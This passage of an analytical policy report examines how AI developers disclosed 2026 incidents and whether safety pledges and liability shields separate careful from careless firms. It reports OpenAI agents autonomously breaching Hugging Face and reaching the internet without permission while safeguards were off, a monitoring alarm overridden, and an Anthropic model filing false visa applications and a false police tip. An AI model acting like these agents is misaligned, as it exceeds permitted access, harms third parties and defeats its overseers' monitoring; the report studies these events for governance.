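The victim, Hugging Face, announced this breach first, on July 16, 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous AI system had carried out from start to finish. The company had detected the intrusion and responded, but eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that it had not identified the model behind the attack.

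OpenAI's staff noticed suspicious activity on the company's network on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible and that it had been testing them with some safeguards turned off.

In August, OpenAI volunteered more in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which says that an internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the breach. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool also raised an alarm on June 27, but the staff on duty decided to let the test continue. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behavior and published their own report.

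The victim's discovery of the breach and the missed warnings suggest that OpenAI was careless beforehand. Its admission the day after it made the connection, and its candor about the warnings, suggest more care afterwards. However, Hugging Face was already investigating and might have identified the models itself, so confessing may simply have been prudent. OpenAI also made corrections that slowed its own work. It delayed some training runs after the breach, and in September, as further incidents came to light, it paused training of its most capable models.

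The legal consequences began in late August, when Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. Other state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. The July admission could have prompted the Alabama subpoena, but OpenAI's detailed account could not have, because OpenAI published it shortly after the subpoena.

On September 29 a public interest group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in a California court. The group wanted an order barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorization, or causing such access (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group said it had diverted its own work and resources to respond to the breach, and argued that OpenAI had broken California's unfair competition and computer access laws. OpenAI called the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court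 to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

The suit is about OpenAI's conduct, but much of what it alleges matches facts that OpenAI had published. According to Lotz, the group objected that OpenAI had disabled safeguards and given its agents tasks they could not solve as intended. OpenAI had acknowledged the reduced safeguards in July, and in August it revealed that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reported that the suit also alleges OpenAI knew its agents were out of control. The August account of missed warnings gives that allegation some support.

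If OpenAI had said nothing, the breach would still have been public, but the group would have had no one to sue until someone else traced the intrusion. How much of the lawsuit counts as a penalty for disclosure therefore depends on how likely someone else was to trace it. If Hugging Face or the police had an 80 percent chance of doing so, silence would have given OpenAI only a 20 percent chance of avoiding the suit. If they had succeeded, OpenAI would have faced a similar suit with less of its own testimony in evidence, and probably an accusation of concealment as well. The suit followed mainly from OpenAI's conduct, and the disclosures made it easier to bring.

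### Anthropic and the visa applications

Outsiders already had the evidence in this case but are not known to have recognized it. The State Department had the 20 visa applications, and the Philadelphia police had a false tip that an Anthropic model had submitted on July 18 about an unsolved murder. The police told reporters that the tip had been flagged as spam and never reached investigators.

Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September. According to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), it told the State Department about the visa applications on October 8 and published a report the next day. The published report covered the Philadelphia tip but gave no details about the other government agencies involved, so Anthropic was more forthcoming with officials than with the public.

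The response was hostile. The White House's Super Intelligence Force described the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". It told Anthropic to help everyone affected and ordered all developers to report incidents, but the order specified no penalty for failing to report. The Philadelphia police called the delay unacceptable, and Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported their reminder that such cases involve grieving families.

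Nearly all of this is part of the disclosure penalty. Officials objected to the conduct and the delay, but they would probably have had nothing to react to if Anthropic had kept quiet. Anthropic also gave up live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). That step would have made sense even if Anthropic had kept the incident secret.

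The complaint about delay combines two failings. Anthropic took more than two months to notice the false tip, then up to about two weeks to tell the police. The first delay suggests weak monitoring, and the second suggests reluctance or slow procedures. If officials count the delay from the day of the incident, a firm that searches its old records exposes itself to blame for everything it finds. Counting from the day of discovery is fairer to firms that search, but it needs to come with some requirement to search, because a firm that never searches would never be late.

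The episode is also mixed evidence of how careful Anthropic was. The company had told the model not to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but it had not ruled out submitting forms, and its monitoring missed the resulting submissions for months. It then found and reported incidents that might otherwise have stayed hidden. An official who had to label the company careful or careless would reach different answers depending on whether they looked at its conduct in July or in October.

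### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) noted that the companies had disclosed cases of their agents hacking outside websites. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the inquiry had begun in the summer, so Anthropic's October report cannot have prompted it. OpenAI's July admission might have, but the exact start date is not public.

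The FTC's demands grew after Anthropic published its report on October 9. On October 14, the agency sent both companies subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) described the subpoenas as one of several steps the administration had taken after models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

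The subpoenas asked for marketing materials and privacy policies as well as records of incidents and safeguards. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and these documents would let it compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. A company cannot avoid that comparison by not reporting hazards, because a subpoena also covers internal files. But without any public incidents, the agency would have had less reason to issue the subpoenas.

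Politics may also have played a part. Anthropic warned in its share-sale filing that its positions on AI policy could lead government bodies to single it out for investigation (Rahman, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*). Curi thought the focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm this, but hostility to Anthropic would not explain the subpoena to OpenAI.

Disclosure alone does not explain the choice of targets either. Meta had also said that its models had hacked real systems during tests, yet by late October the FTC had confirmed subpoenas only to OpenAI and Anthropic. It planned to send more. Nobody outside the agency can say how much disclosure, misconduct and political conflict each contributed, because all three were present at once and so few companies were involved. The timing suggests only that Anthropic's October report did not start the inquiry but may have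 intensified it.

### What protection would do to the evidence

OpenAI and Anthropic made these reports before November, when the White House task force urged agencies to limit liability for firms that report incidents, so neither company could count on protection. A report that exposes a firm to lawsuits is better evidence of care than one that carries no such risk, provided that the risk deters careless firms from reporting more than it deters careful ones.

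In the example of 200 developers, suppose the disclosure penalty leads careless firms to withhold half of the hazards they find, while careful firms still report everything. Officials then receive 24 reports from careful firms and 6 from careless ones, so a report is 80 percent likely to come from a careful firm. A safe harbor that removed the penalty would bring in the 6 missing reports and lower that figure back to two-thirds. The government would learn of more hazards, but a report would be weaker evidence that the firm filing it is careful.

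The effect reverses if careful firms have more to fear from reporting. They keep fuller records, so each report may give a plaintiff more evidence. If careful firms withheld half of their findings and the others withheld none, officials would receive 12 reports from each group and could infer nothing about care. Removing the penalty would then add 12 reports and make each one more informative about whether the firm is careful.

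## Did the White House and Seoul commitments separate careful from careless developers?

Nobody can yet observe which developers would accept legal protection in return for reporting hazards, because the White House task force began urging it only in November 2026. But since 2023 governments have asked AI developers to publicly pledge to test their models and share what they learn about dangers. Firms could choose whether to sign, and researchers have since checked what some signers did.

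The pledges are an imperfect test of a safe harbor because they offered no legal protection. A firm that signed gained publicity and perhaps some goodwill from officials. In the example of Larkfield and Oakmere, empty joining cost 5. With no inspectors or penalty, either firm would sign if the publicity was worth more than 5 to it, and the pledge would give neither a reason to test more than it already did. The theory therefore predicts pooling, in which careful and careless firms both sign.

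### What sixteen companies promised the White House

In July 2023 the Biden White House secured eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Another eight companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) set out what the sixteen companies had promised and scored them on it in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

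The companies agreed to have their own staff and outside experts red-team their models, which means trying to make the models misbehave. They agreed to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They would also reward outsiders who found flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their models could and could not do. Finally, they promised to study AI's risks to society and to apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

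In the remaining commitment, which concerned hazard evidence, signers promised only to "work toward" sharing information with governments and one another about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Like the other commitments, it included no test of whether a firm had done enough.

Companies gave up almost nothing by joining. The commitments set no penalty for falling short, and the White House created no mechanism to monitor the companies. The July version applied mainly to models more powerful than the best then available (such as GPT-4 and Claude 2), so a company that never passed that level would have had to do very little. In September the White House changed the comparison to each signer's own most advanced model, so weaker developers also took on meaningful commitments by signing.

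### How they scored

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They gave a company a point for an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

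The average score was 53 percent, though Wang and colleagues give 52 percent in the abstract of the published version. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 points. Anthropic scored 80 percent, Google 77 and Microsoft 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, or 4 points, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Their average score is 17 percent in the abstract, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero, but 23 percent in a detailed table in the paper, with ten at zero. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which the researchers list among the zeros in one place and give full marks in another.

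The results for single indicators help more than the totals in judging whether firms joined emptily.

| What a company's own documents showed | Companies out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reported its models' capabilities | 16 |
| It joined a forum for safety standards and information | 16 |
| It shared information about dangers with other companies | 9 |
| Its forum passed on information about risks | 7 |
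| It red-teamed its own models | 7 |
| It published safety evaluations | 5 |
| It shared non-public information with the government | 2 |
| It red-teamed for every risk named in the commitments | 2 |

All sixteen companies got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium set up by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government. Both had signed agreements that let the institute examine their models directly. The other indicator that every company met was reporting what its models can do, which is also a form of advertising.

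Every firm took part where membership was enough, but very few did where the promise required handing something over. This is roughly what we would expect if firms joined without intending to follow through. It does not prove that the other fourteen did so, since some may have told officials about dangers privately and some had no frontier model to report on.

Eight of the companies received full marks on the four indicators for labeling AI-generated content even though they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. Those four points equal Apple's total score.

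### Early signers and late signers

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent. If the most eager firms had signed first, the date of signing would give outsiders some evidence of care, even though the signature itself did not. Wang and colleagues doubt that the first group did better merely because it had longer to publish documents, since both groups had more than 15 months. They hypothesize that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

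The order of signing also reflected whom the government had approached. In May 2023, two months before any company signed, the President and Vice President called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Officials chose these companies for how advanced their technology was, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes them as at the forefront of AI innovation. The same four later received the four highest scores.

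Membership in an industry association predicts the scores even better than the signing date does. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, which works on the safe development of advanced AI, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten averaged 41. The July group consists of those six and Inflection. Inflection scored 37 percent, below the September group's average, though it had lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft in early 2024. Without Inflection, the early signers and the forum's members are the same six companies, so the data cannot separate the effect of signing early from that of belonging to the forum. The forum has also published technical reports intended partly to help firms meet voluntary commitments.

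The kind of business a company is in explains the scores better than its size does. Apple, IBM and Nvidia were much bigger than Anthropic and scored far lower. A frontier developer red-teams its models and writes long safety documents in the normal course of its work, whereas a company such as Adobe or Salesforce has less occasion to do either. Early signing therefore mostly showed that a company was a frontier developer. It would not help an official choose between Larkfield and Oakmere, which are both frontier developers and would both have signed in July.

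The scores do not separate frontier developers from one another very well either. Among the forum's six members, the highest and lowest scores differ by five indicators out of 30. The two researchers who first scored the companies disagreed on an average of about seven indicators per company. Discussion settled those disagreements, but a different team could plausibly have ranked the six differently.

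### A score for publishing

A company could keep every promise and still score badly. Only the commitment on public reporting required it to publish anything, so a zero on another indicator may mean that the company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. Companies have a good reason not to describe in detail how they secure model weights, because the details would help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish.

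Suppose Larkfield does what 25 of the indicators describe but documents only 15, while Oakmere does and documents 15. Both score 50 percent. If Oakmere has better writers, it can also earn points for very small efforts, because the researchers credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it had partnered with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

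Companies' own accounts were not always reliable. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by releasing documents about its models' capabilities and limits, but the researchers gave no credit for these under information sharing because they were public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty program without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems. Anthropic made checking easier by publishing a page that matches each of its commitments to what it has done. But a firm that publishes such a page is likely to score better than an equally careful firm that does not.

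An earlier check reached similar results using different evidence. On the first anniversary of the commitments, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signers what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the article found that companies had taken steps on red-teaming and marking AI-generated content and had invested in safety research, but had made less progress on sharing information and on reports from outsiders.

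In 2026, the two top-ranked companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, were responsible for the Hugging Face breach and the visa applications. These incidents do not show that they are the least careful of the sixteen, since they build some of the most capable models, test them heavily and published much of what is known about both incidents. But the ranking would have been a poor guide to which developers needed no monitoring.

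One of the 30 indicators, on empowering trust and safety teams, turned out to be relevant to the breach. It required evidence that such a team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks, and OpenAI did not earn the point. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* recounts a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the breach. But the indicator would not have singled OpenAI out, because 14 of the 16 companies missed the point, including Anthropic and Microsoft.

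The scores also cannot show whether signing changed anything, because Wang and colleagues did not score the companies for the period before July 2023 and did not score any company that hadn't signed. If OpenAI would have published the same documents anyway, its 83 percent reflects its habits rather than the effect of signing. But the members' scores ranged from 13 to 83 percent, so one could infer little about a firm from its membership alone.

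### The Seoul frameworks

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, each company that signed the commitments promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. Outsiders could check whether a company had published one. The framework had to explain how the company would measure and respond to severe risks from its models, and to set thresholds beyond which it would regard a risk as intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risk below its thresholds, it promised not to develop or release the model.

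On paper, the Seoul commitment is much stricter than the 2023 White House pledge. A company that stops work on a model gives up revenue, and one that takes big risks would have to stop more often, so the promise could in principle cost a careless developer more than a careful one. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. Oakmere could set its thresholds so high that no model would ever reach them and still have published a framework. As with the White House commitments, breaking the promise carried no penalty.

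Sixteen companies initially signed the Seoul commitments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also lists companies that joined later, the last of them in the week before the French summit. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the research group METR, covers 20 signers. By December 2025, 12 of them had published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

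Ten months after the deadline, eight of the 20 signers had still not fully kept their promise to publish a framework for severe risks. Six had published none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices.

Some signers published a framework and others did not, but it is hard to say why. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum published one, while the three Chinese signers, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, did not. Lack of staff can't be the whole explanation, because Magic, a small start-up, wrote a framework and Mistral, a much better-known company, did not. Carelessness might explain some of the gaps, as might differences between countries in pressure from customers and politicians.

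A published framework may also be weak. METR warns that listing a framework does not mean endorsing its substance, and it refers readers to a critical article from the Federation of American Scientists. *Can Preparedness Frameworks Pull Their Weight?* criticized frameworks for underspecifying their risk thresholds and planning safeguards that were not cautious enough. Vague thresholds are a particular problem for separating careful developers from careless ones, because they let a company test a model first and then decide what its promise meant.

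Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause. Anyone counting published frameworks would have given Anthropic the same mark before and after the change.

The change does not prove that Anthropic was less careful than companies that kept their frameworks intact, because its original policy was specific enough for observers to notice and complain when it became weaker. Mistral had not published a framework, so nobody could accuse it of weakening one. A company with a vague framework has a similar advantage, because it can relax its practices without revising the framework.

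### The White House accord of September 2026

Two more pledges followed the incidents of 2026. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls" and to work with an independent external auditor to assess whether they worked. Each company would also set up a board committee to review the reports of internal and external auditors, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Duball adds that the controls are meant to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developer intends, and to keep it from hacking into other systems.

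The auditor is the most promising part of the accord. The 2023 commitments included testing by outsiders, but no outsider was to check whether a company had kept its word. An auditor who examined the safety work itself would make the pledge more demanding for Oakmere, which would have to start doing that work, than for a developer already doing it. But the accord left open who would qualify as an auditor, and the White House announced no way of enforcing it.

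Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said a committee of about ten people would watch over it. He also told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, which is what an auditor would have to do. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to, so signing required little more of them.

None of the steps in these accounts requires a company to tell the government about a hazard. Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications nine days after the ceremony, before the White House task force had ordered developers to report incidents.

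Signing did not separate developers by their earlier records. OpenAI, which scored 83 percent on the 2023 commitments, signed alongside Nvidia, which scored 50 percent, and xAI, which has no score because it did not sign in 2023. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the developers were "moving together as one". The companies signed together on the same afternoon, so signing did not set any of them apart from the others. Not signing did not indicate carelessness either, since Microsoft and Amazon did not sign but had both published safety frameworks and scored above average in 2023.

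Commentators disagreed about whether the accord was a real first step. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path toward a standard for self-regulation, but noted that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also called it a start, and its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Basu (2026) was more critical in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizing the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

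Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned relying so heavily on self-policing after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Both objections concern whether the accord will change what companies do. Even if it does, the government will learn little about which companies needed to change unless the auditors' reports differ from company to company.

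### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, on November 9, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signers. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The call remained open to other signers. The list in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, includes the United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone but not Sakana AI.

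The declaration comes closer than the September accord to addressing hazard evidence. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to having ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. The signers also support systems for early warning and incident reporting.

Several of these promises are easy to satisfy without doing anything new. A company that has not looked for risks has the least to do under a promise to disclose known ones. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistently with their existing practices. A company whose existing practice is to keep evaluators out could argue that it already complies. The signers also "recognize the value" of better incident reporting arrangements and of sharing timely information, which is weaker than promising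 to report incidents. The text differs slightly between versions. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version include verification among the matters that urgently need results, but the version on the Canadian site omits the word.

Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign the declaration. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, had complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc also noted that it sets no shared limits on risk.

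The Paris Call might seem to separate developers better than the September accord, because some large developers signed it and others did not. The table compares eleven companies, all of which also signed the Seoul commitments.

| | Score on the 2023 commitments | Seoul framework published by December 2025 | Signed the September 2026 accord | Signed the Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
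| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | 77% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | 73% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | 67% | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | 50% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 43% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inflection | 37% | No | No | No |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No | No | Yes |
| xAI | Did not sign | Yes | Yes | No |

The scores show a faint pattern in the direction that sorting would predict. Among the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the three that signed in Paris averaged 79 percent on the 2023 commitments and the three that did not averaged 70, a difference of fewer than three indicators out of 30. Google, which did not sign, had outscored Microsoft, which did. Mistral signed the new promise although, as of December 2025, it had not kept its Seoul commitment.

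Politics could explain which commitments developers signed at least as well as care does. The Paris Call was a French initiative that the US government did not join, and it drew French and Canadian developers such as Mistral and Cohere. The September accord was an American initiative, and only American companies signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed everything in the table, including both of these. They may be more careful than their rivals, but they may also have had the most to gain from looking careful that autumn, after the incidents their models had caused.

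### Standards for judging firms, or free publicity

Supporters of pledges can point out that a promise gives outsiders something to hold a company to. Wang and colleagues could build their scorecard only because the companies had agreed to a text, from which each of the 30 indicators is drawn. METR can name the companies without frameworks because they had promised to write one. On this reading, a pledge lets outsiders separate careful firms from careless ones later, even if signing it does not separate them at the time.

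Breaking a promise can also bring a penalty that its text does not mention. The FTC might accuse a company of deceiving consumers if it advertised a safety pledge and then ignored it. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. Duball noticed that he left out the FTC, which confirmed the next day that it was investigating AI companies. The FTC would have an easier case against a firm that missed a promised deadline for publishing a framework than against one that had agreed to "work toward" sharing information.

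Apple's record is evidence for the cynical reading. When Apple signed in July 2024, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation" and said Apple's signature cemented them further. By the end of that year, Apple's documents supported 4 of the 30 indicators, and the government had not withdrawn its praise. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company that has changed nothing appear to have taken significant action.

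Both readings fit the evidence, because they describe different moments. Officials publicize a company's commitments when it signs, and any checking comes later. The first comprehensive study of what the companies had done, by Wang and colleagues, appeared more than two years after the first companies signed. A careless company could enjoy the praise until then, and afterward face a low score in an academic paper that few of its customers would read.

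Shortening that delay would make pledges more useful for telling companies apart. Wang and colleagues suggest that each signer publish a report after six months on what it has done about each commitment and what it changed as a result. They also recommend stating in advance what evidence would count as keeping a promise. Finally, they recommend writing different commitments for companies in different businesses, so that a firm with no image models does not get points for labeling images. The White House did some of this in 2024, when it secured separate promises on sexual abuse imagery and gave Meta and Microsoft different obligations based on the platforms they run.

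Publishing the standard matters too. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in August 2026 the White House reviewed a framework for evaluating AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, and then declined to release it. Officials might use such a document to compare developers privately, but customers and researchers could not, because they would not know what the companies had agreed to meet.

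A safe harbor with the same terms as these pledges would probably sort developers worse than the pledges did. Signing brought a company a mention in a press release, and even that attracted firms that could then show little follow-through. Protection from lawsuits or fines would be worth far more, especially to a careless firm. The eight Seoul signers that had not produced a full framework kept everything the commitments had given them. If legal protection had depended on the framework, a regulator could have revoked that protection, but would first have had to decide whether a thin framework with generous thresholds qualified.

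## What protection has been offered, and could a careless developer get it?

In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which would have tied legal protection to a published safety plan. Four other recent offers also trade some kind of protection for openness: a bill in Congress, a bill in California, a European code of practice, and advice that the White House task force gave federal agencies. The same questions help in judging all five: what the firm must do, who checks that it has, what the protection covers, and how the firm can lose it.

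### What the Illinois bill covered

SB 3444 applied to developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. It would have freed them from liability for "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm counted only if the model had helped someone create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or had acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

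This definition would have left Larkfield exposed to the lawsuit it most fears. If criminals used its model to shut down water pumps and 200 people were seriously hurt, the victims could sue as usual, because the attack would involve none of the listed weapons and people would have directed it. If the model attacked the pumps on its own, Larkfield could claim the shield. Ball's proposal for private certification had the opposite emphasis, protecting developers when customers misused a model.

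Under SB 3444's threshold, a developer whose model acted alone and injured 99 people would face every claim, but with one more victim it might face none. The bill removed claims altogether, and only for the worst disasters, although a cap could be justified for claims that no company could pay. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face fell far below the threshold, so the bill would not have stopped the lawsuit that followed.

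### The condition that summaries left out

A developer could not use the shield if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It also had to publish a safety and security protocol, publish a transparency report when it released the model, and have "adhered to that safety and security protocol prior to the release". Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, and PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, described the publishing requirement but left out the adherence requirement, which would have disqualified a developer that published a protocol and then ignored it.

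The adherence condition was still easy to meet. It stopped applying at release, although the protocol had to describe how the developer would monitor its model afterward. Oakmere could promise careful monitoring, release its model and close the monitoring team a week later. It would keep the shield unless a court found that closing the team was reckless.

The developer also wrote the protocol it had to follow. The bill listed seven topics but required only a high-level summary of each. One topic was "whether and how" the developer would use outside assessors, so a firm could answer that it would not. Another was the actions it "may take" if a model crossed a danger threshold. The transparency report had to summarize test results. However, the developer could redact both the protocol and the report to protect trade secrets and security, and no official would review the redactions.

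Suppose Larkfield promises forty tests and runs thirty-nine, while Oakmere promises three and runs them all. Only Larkfield has failed to follow its protocol, so the requirement to follow it burdens the careful firm more. A court might forgive one missed test, but Larkfield's lawyers would probably advise it to promise less next time.

The recklessness test had a similar flaw. Recklessness usually means going ahead despite a known danger. Larkfield's logs show that it knew about its filter's weakness, while Oakmere never tested and has no record of one. Victims could argue that refusing to test was itself reckless, but because the bill excused ordinary negligence, they would have to prove something worse.

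### Models similar to earlier ones

A developer could skip writing the protocol, following it and producing the report if it did "not reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or risks of critical harm between the new model and one it had already evaluated. The earlier evaluation had to be substantially similar to what the bill required.

The exception is sensible because developers update their models often, and a new report on every small change would add little. The text also has one safeguard against gradual drift, which is that developers must compare the new model with one they evaluated. If Oakmere evaluates its first model and then releases ten slightly stronger ones under the exception, it has to compare the eleventh model with the first, and by then the difference may be large.

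However, the bill only required the developer to have evaluated the earlier model, not that the model had passed. If tests showed that a model could help people make a biological weapon, an equally dangerous successor would still be similar to a model the developer had evaluated. Releasing the successor might be reckless, but the exception itself would not rule it out.

The developer also made the comparison itself, before anyone else had seen the new model. Firms often learn only through testing that a model has gained a dangerous ability, so a firm that skipped the tests would have little reason to foresee a difference. A court could use the word "reasonably" to reject a guess that no sensible developer would have made, but only after the disaster, and Oakmere could point out that its new model was about the same size as the old one and trained in much the same way.

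### Two shortcuts, and no inspector

SB 3444 gave developers two other ways to qualify. A firm that had produced a substantially similar protocol would count as compliant if it agreed to be bound by the European Union's safety and security requirements for the most capable models. It would also qualify if it let a US federal agency examine its models and publish information from evaluations of released models.

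Both shortcuts required an agreement but no particular result. A developer had to agree to the European requirements, but the text did not address a developer that later broke them. On the federal route, the agency had to have access, but it did not have to run any tests, and the model did not have to do well on them. Neither shortcut expressly required the developer to publish or follow its protocol.

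The likely federal partner is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The center is meant to be independent, but in November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration might therefore help or punish a particular developer by influencing whether that developer got an agreement, and with it protection under Illinois law.

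No agency would have checked whether a developer was following its protocol. A developer with a federal agreement would have had to certify to the state attorney general that it had one. A false certification would have violated the act, but the act set no penalty for violations. In practice, victims' lawyers would have done the checking, since they could demand the developer's records after at least 100 people had been killed or seriously hurt, or $1 billion of property destroyed.

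If those lawyers proved that Oakmere had ignored its protocol, Oakmere would lose the shield and owe what it would have owed without the bill. In the earlier worked example, a penalty of that kind deterred empty joining only if checks caught more than 95 percent of empty joiners. Oakmere could avoid that risk by writing a weak protocol and following it.

### OpenAI for, Anthropic against

OpenAI supported the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its Global Affairs team testified in Illinois that inconsistent state rules could create friction without making anyone much safer, and that state laws can help if they move toward a common federal system. Another OpenAI representative told reporters that the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. These arguments support having one set of safety rules, but they don't justify excusing a firm that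 follows those rules from paying for a disaster it caused through negligence.

Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state government relations called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". According to Munis, the company backed a rival Illinois bill, SB 3261, which required published safety and child protection plans and set up a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people.

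Developers did not have to apply for the shield, so one company's support for the bill and the other's opposition do not show that the shield screened developers. Anthropic already published a safety framework and reports on its models, so it would probably have been protected whether or not it supported the bill. It gave up little by opposing the bill, and may have improved its reputation.

Legal scholars were mostly critical. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that a company's state of mind usually doesn't matter legally when its activity is highly dangerous, and that intent would be very hard to prove where AI was involved. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, objected that firms would get near-total protection for meeting a very weak requirement. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested making developers carry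 insurance instead, which would give insurers a reason to work out the risks. Insurance could also help with sorting, because an insurer that could tell the two firms apart would charge Oakmere higher premiums than Larkfield.

The bill had little support in Illinois. Secure AI, a policy group, said 90 percent of the residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability. PPC Land reports that by April, Cunningham was saying the final version was very unlikely to contain sweeping relief for developers. OpenAI later disavowed the bill, and Illinois enacted a different law.

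### The RISE Act and professional users

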